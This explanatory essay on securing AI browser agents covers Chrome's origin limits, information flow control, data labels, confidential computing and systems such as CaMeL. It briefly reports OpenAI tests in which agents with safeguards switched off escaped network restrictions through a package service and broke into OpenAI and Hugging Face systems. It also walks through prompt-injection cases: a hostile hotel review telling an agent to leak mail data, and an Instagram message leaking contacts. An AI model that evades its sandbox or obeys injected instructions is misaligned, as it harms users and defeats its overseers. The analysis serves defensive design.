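Komoroske had already dismissed defences that add another layer of language models as "fundamentally non-viable". His dismissal is too sweeping to apply to Chrome's design, which shields the critic from web pages and combines it with fixed rules. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes his objection more carefully: a second model is still unpredictable, and attackers can look for inputs it misjudges.

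The first release was also simpler than the design, tracking only the origins on which the agent could act. Weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini still reading frames from other origins, though their tests don't show whether the gate had approved them. The design interrupts the user and sometimes keeps the agent from seeing a page it needs. Parker says the team will tune the system to reduce needless friction. Repeated confirmations may also protect people less over time. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that users tire of prompts and stop heeding them.

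The wall also leaves some attacks possible. If a user asks the agent to find travel dates in an email and book a hotel, both the mail site and the hotel site are relevant to the task. A hostile review on the hotel's page might contain an instruction to copy something from the user's mail into a public review. The origin sets would permit the transfer, and only the critic, Chrome's injection detector or a confirmation could stop it.

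Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from January 2026, proposes a stricter rule based on what the agent has already read:

- With nothing from any origin in the conversation, the agent may contact any site.
- After reading from one origin, it may contact only that origin.
- After reading from two or more, it may contact none.

This rule would keep stolen mail data from reaching the hotel site, but it would also block the booking. The agent could read the dates and compare hotels, but the user would have to make the reservation. Web search would be available only at the start, because results mix content from many sources. The rule also can't separate people who share an origin. Trail of Bits showed that a malicious Instagram message could make an agent leak the recipient's contacts through Instagram's own chat, and the rule would still let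 the agent use that chat.

A strict rule could also strengthen the companies that Komoroske worries about. Gmail and Google Calendar are different origins, so an independent browser agent that read both would lose its network access. Google could combine the same data on its own servers, where the browser's rule doesn't apply. Google's assistant would then have an advantage because Google holds the data, much as the aggregation ratchet predicts.

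For agents that run code, Willison (2026) recommends a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords inside. The sandbox protects the user's accounts by keeping the agent out of them, so it suits programming better than managing mail. Komoroske calls sandboxing "necessary but nowhere near sufficient" and mocks people who put OpenClaw in a sandbox and then give it all their data.

Cutting off an agent's network access completely is also difficult. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes internal tests at OpenAI in which some of the models' safeguards were switched off. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around their network restrictions, then broke into systems at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

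Komoroske's simplest remedy has a similar drawback to Trail of Bits' rule. He would put the data and the untrusted program in an isolated environment that can show things only to the user. The program couldn't book anything, and even a remote image or a link could leak data. He would prefer to block only dangerous network requests, which requires tracking where each piece of data goes in the software. Today's apps are too large and opaque for that, he writes, so developers would have to rebuild them from small parts that the system can track. Roesner and Kohlbrenner want researchers to explore both approaches, with a separate agent for each origin and some way to track or limit what passes between them.

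## Whether rules attached to data could replace isolation

Komoroske would attach rules to data and have the system enforce them wherever the data go. He named this approach "contextual flow control" in September 2024. Bits and Bobs' *New laws of physics for software* (2024) describes it as combining two older ideas. Contextual integrity defines which movements of information are proper, and information flow control stops the improper ones. If the combination works, a stranger's program could safely have both private data and a network connection, which the iron triangle rules out.

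In *Bits and Bobs 12/8/25*, Komoroske (2025) writes that the same-origin model "shouldn't go away" but shouldn't be the only model. His own design also needs isolation, because it can track data only as they pass between separate software modules.

### Which flows are proper

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain why people accept some uses of their information and resent others. A patient expects a doctor to discuss test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. Nissenbaum considers a flow of information proper if it follows the norms of the setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared.

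Komoroske paraphrases this as "My data is used in line with my interest and intent", which is narrower. The norms of a setting can override one person's wishes, as when a doctor has to report an infectious disease that the patient would rather keep private. Komoroske's version lets the user decide which uses are appropriate. That is easier to build into software, but it works badly for information that concerns several people.

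### One itinerary, step by step

Information flow control dates from the 1970s. Its strictest goal is noninterference, which *Cocoon* (Lamba, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) defines as a guarantee that high-secrecy values cannot affect low-secrecy ones. A program that reads a secret diagnosis and then sends out "yes" or "no" depending on what it found breaks this guarantee, even though it copied no text.

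In a simple version, each piece of data has a label that lists who may receive it. Anything computed from several inputs may go only to recipients that all of the inputs allow:

> recipients(result) = recipients(input 1) ∩ recipients(input 2) ∩ …

Suppose Ana asks an agent to plan a trip. The agent reads a hotel's web page, a calendar Ana shares with her partner Ben, and an email in which a friend discusses both their flights and an illness.

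| Data | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|
| Friend's email | Ana |
| Shared calendar | Ana, Ben |
| Hotel's page | Anyone |
| Draft itinerary made from all of them | Ana |

The agent then tries to send the itinerary to the hotel's site. The hotel isn't on the label, so the system blocks the request. The system doesn't need to find the illness in the text or work out why the agent tried to send it. The label also keeps the itinerary from Ben.

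To book a room, Ana needs an explicit exception, which computer scientists call declassification. Her release rule might allow only a check-in date and a check-out date to go to the hotel she has chosen. A small trusted routine takes the two dates from the itinerary, confirms that they are dates and adds the hotel to their label, leaving the label on the rest of the itinerary unchanged.

Even this rule can let data leak. There are 66,430 ways to choose two different dates in one year, so a hostile program could encode any four-digit PIN in a booking's dates. The routine should therefore take the dates from a source that the attacker can't alter, or show them to Ana, who would probably notice an odd booking such as a nine-month stay.

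A second set of labels can record how much the system trusts each input, and a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. Strangers write the reviews on the hotel's page, so an agent that has read them produces untrusted output. The system can prevent untrusted output from determining where Ana's mail goes. If a review contains an instruction to forward her mail, the system can block the forwarding even when the model follows the instruction, which Chrome's origin limits can't always do.

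### Type checking for privacy

Bits and Bobs compares the method to type checking, in which a compiler rejects programs with errors such as multiplying a name by a date. In Komoroske's version, the compiler would also reject any program whose data flows break the user's privacy rules. A language model could read the error messages and revise the program until it passed.

In *Bits and Bobs 4/27/26*, Komoroske (2026) gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects programs with data races. These are bugs in which parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. He writes that a language model can try any workaround and the result will still be safe from data races. Lamba and colleagues apply the idea to privacy by checking secrecy labels while a Rust program compiles. Some earlier systems needed modified languages or slowed programs down.

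Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe`, and inside that code the compiler no longer guarantees the absence of data races. Release rules create a similar weakness, because a model that can write its own release rule can make any leak pass the check. Whoever builds the system has to prevent the model from writing those rules. A compiler can also enforce only the rules it has, so if Ana's rule lets the hotel see her whole calendar, a program that sends the hotel the whole calendar will compile.

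### Enforcing the rules on other people's computers

A label protects data only where some program checks it. If Ana's calendar reaches an ordinary server, the server's owner can copy the entries and ignore the label. Komoroske therefore adds confidential computing, which runs software in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. He also adds remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying exactly which software is running there.

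In *Bits and Bobs 2/18/25*, Komoroske (2025) combines these in what he calls an "Open Attested Runtime Fabric". The runtime is the layer that runs other people's programs and would check the labels. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The developers publish the runtime's source code.
2. A server loads the runtime into protected memory, where the server's operator can neither read the data nor change the program.
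3. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the loaded code, and the user's device checks it before sending any data.
4. Outside experts compare the fingerprint with the published code. A public log records the versions in use, which makes it harder to slip one user an altered copy.

The last step works only if outsiders can build the same program from the source and get the same fingerprint. Servers can also check one another this way, so data could move through a network of machines whose owners the user has no reason to trust.

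In his September 2025 notes, Komoroske imagines a shopper visiting Pottery Barn's site, where the company's software uses her budget, her mood board and photographs of her living room to show the room with new furniture. Neither Pottery Barn nor any other company sees the data. The picture's label would allow it to go only to the shopper. If she buys a sofa, a rule must allow her order to be released to Pottery Barn, which learns at least what she bought.

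Local-first software, which keeps the main copy of a person's data on their own devices, avoids most of this machinery. Komoroske tells Every that he admires the movement but finds its approach hard to turn into a consumer product. Devices that go offline and reconnect at unpredictable times have to reconcile their copies, and someone out with a phone can't reach a laptop switched off at home. An attested server is always available, but the user has to trust the chip's maker and the physical security of a remote machine.

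### What attestation leaves unproved

In the essay, Komoroske calls attestation "mathematical proof" of what software is running, and looks forward to apps that are "verifiably trustworthy" regardless of who made them. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a fingerprint only identifies a program, which can still have bugs or send data to an advertiser. A Techdirt reader made the related point that an attacker can exploit a bug after the attestation succeeds.

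Komoroske's design supports a better answer than the one in his essay. Users would need to attest and inspect only the runtime, because it would confine the apps. Experts can examine one shared program far more closely than thousands of small ones. But a serious bug in that program would expose everyone who uses it.

The mathematics also covers only the signature. The rest depends on the hardware keeping its signing keys secret, and the Techdirt reader doubted that any chip could do that if its owner was determined to tamper with it. In 2025, several academic groups defeated the protections on Intel and AMD chips with inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory, and in some cases recovered keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog whose author supports confidential computing,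 wrote in April that confidential computing's record of vulnerabilities grows every year and that its attestation infrastructure doesn't work at scale.

The best reply comes from the same blog, Unmitigated Risk, where *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* argues that the attacks show "there is now a boundary worth attacking, measuring, and improving". On an ordinary server, the operator can read the data without attacking anything. The messaging service Signal has used attestation since 2017 when finding which of a user's contacts also use it, and its app checks that the server is running the expected open-source code.

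That reply works better for Signal than for Komoroske's larger plan. He wants to use machines run by people the user doesn't know, who can open the case and attach equipment to the memory. A large cloud company can at least guard its buildings and watch its staff. Until the hardware is secure against physical tampering by its owner, cautious users have a reason to prefer servers run by large companies, which would bring back some of the centralisation he wants to escape.

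### Who writes the release rules

The itinerary's label was already too strict, because it kept Ben from learning when Ana is leaving, which he would presumably like to know. Longer tasks make this worse. Each new input can remove recipients but never add them, so an agent that has read all of Ana's data soon can't share anything.

This is one reason Komoroske wants developers to rebuild today's apps from small parts. The system has to treat anything that leaves a large, opaque app as if it contained all the app's data. With small modules, one module could read the friend's email and pass on only the flight times, so the module that plans the trip would never receive anything about the illness. In the September 2025 notes, he calls getting to these small pieces "the hard part" and compares the work to a journey through the desert.

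Small modules need fewer release rules, but they still need some, because the flight times come from a private email. If Ana has to approve every release, she gets the permission dialogs that Komoroske hates. He wrote in December 2025 that controlling one's own data now means thinking about it constantly, which isn't worth the effort. He wants a "resonant privacy model" whose defaults match what people would expect, but he says more about how it should feel than about how anyone would write those defaults. If experts or companies write them, users have to trust those experts or companies instead of the app developers.

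The February 2025 notes describe one method that could work without asking the user. The system would measure how distinctive each network request is. If thousands of people have recently asked for the weather in Berkeley, one more anonymous request reveals little. A request for a rare address might be a signal planted by an attacker, so the system would treat it as dangerous. This could spare users many dialogs, but an attacker with thousands of fake accounts could make a rare address look common. It also doesn't help with a hotel booking, which has to identify the guest.

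Some of the essay's examples need more than a label. Komoroske suggests a rule that lets calendar data leave only as combined statistics that are provably anonymous. A list of permitted recipients can't establish anonymity, so someone has to choose a mathematical standard for it and decide how much risk to accept. That risk depends on what the recipient already knows. He also suggests emails that people may read but not forward. Software can disable the forward button, but it can't stop a reader from photographing the screen.

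### Who the rules would serve

Mike Masnick welcomed the essay on Techdirt but was cautious about secure hardware. He cited the writer Cory Doctorow, who has warned that such systems can be abused and calls the machines "demon-haunted computers". Masnick thought the technology might free people from platforms or give platforms more sophisticated forms of control, and that "the key difference is who controls the policies".

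Ana's phone can use attestation to avoid sending data to a server that runs the wrong software, but a video service can also use it to refuse to send films to a computer whose owner has modified it. Similarly, a ban on forwarding that travels with data could protect a private letter or stop an employee from showing an incriminating memo to a journalist. Another Techdirt reader feared that protected chips might search for copyright violations on someone else's behalf.

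Komoroske mainly proposes the benign use, in which a user checks a company's server. But in his design, machines also check that every other machine runs an unmodified copy of the runtime. If a user changed the copy on her own machine, even to fix a fault or remove a rule she disliked, her machine would fail that check. Open source would let her read the code and make her own version, but other machines on the network could still refuse to connect to it. Whoever approves new versions of the runtime would therefore have considerable power.

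Masnick's question also came up in a manifesto that he, Komoroske, Simon Willison and others wrote together. *The Resonant Computing Manifesto*, as Komoroske (2025) first shared it on 22 October, required that users "stay in full control of their data and context". Six days later the authors changed this wording and added contextual integrity to the manifesto's principles. The current text, by Appleton, Arbesman, Barcay and colleagues (2025), acknowledges that data often involve several stakeholders and makes people the "primary stewards" of their own context.

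The new wording is more accurate, because Ana's friend has an interest in who learns about the illness and Ben has an interest in the shared calendar. But "primary steward" doesn't settle disagreements among the three of them. Ben can block Ana's booking if the system needs everyone's consent, and Ana can release her friend's medical news if she can decide alone. Nissenbaum's norms might help, since most people would agree that a hotel may be given the dates but not the diagnosis, but somebody still has to turn that agreement into rules.

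### What people have built

Browser researchers tried attaching labels to web data a decade before Komoroske's essay. W3C's draft standard *Confinement with Origin Web Labels* (COWL) gives the example of a site that sends a user's password to another company's strength checker. The checker can contact any server until it reads the password. After that, COWL lets it communicate only with the original site, even if it passes the password to another frame.

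COWL covers only part of what Komoroske wants. Websites, not users, set the labels, and the draft is meant for code that is "buggy but not malicious". A malicious program could pass data through a covert channel, for example by varying its processor use in a pattern that another program can measure. The designers built versions for Firefox and Chromium, but no major browser adopted the standard.

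Work on AI agents has revived the method. In *Bits and Bobs 3/17/25*, Komoroske (2025) proposed splitting an agent in two. One part would plan the steps from the user's goal and the format of the data, without seeing the data itself. The data, including any hostile instructions, would then flow through connections already in place. Later that month, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, which works in much the same way. One model turns the user's request into a short program, and a second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it before every action.

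In the revised paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That is a small loss for the added security, but the researchers had written policies for a known set of tools, whereas Komoroske wants rules for software that nobody has written yet. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in May 2025, labels data for both secrecy and trustworthiness. It hides untrusted text from the planning model but lets the model retrieve limited facts about it. In 2026 GitHub introduced labels for its tools' outputs, but such labels help only if the agent's software checks them before it acts.

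Companies have taken confidential computing further. Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too large for a phone, to a public log. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, reports that Nvidia's version of the technology now supports Apple's service on Google's cloud. In November 2025 the start-up Confident Security released OpenPCC, an open-source standard for protecting company data that pass through AI tools, according to Axios' *New open-source wrapper keeps AI data private* (2025). These systems protect data from the people who run the servers, but they aren't designed to run a stranger's program on someone's email and control where the results go.

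Common Tools is trying to build that missing part. A summary of its code changes by Exceeds AI describes work on storage, synchronisation and debugging up to April 2026, though it is a weak source because software generated it. This is evidence of active development but not of a finished product. In his February 2026 notes, Komoroske still described a "secure fabric" for his data as something he wanted. In it, people would work on data from their existing services and save the results back to those services, until they no longer needed them.

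That plan depends on the existing services letting the data out, and the fabric can't protect any copy that returns to them. Komoroske noted in December 2025 that Crosshatch, a company that tried to get services to share what they knew about their users, was shutting down. He concluded that "silos want data to come in, not out", and that the answer was to make silos unnecessary. But a fabric that starts empty has to get its first data from those silos.
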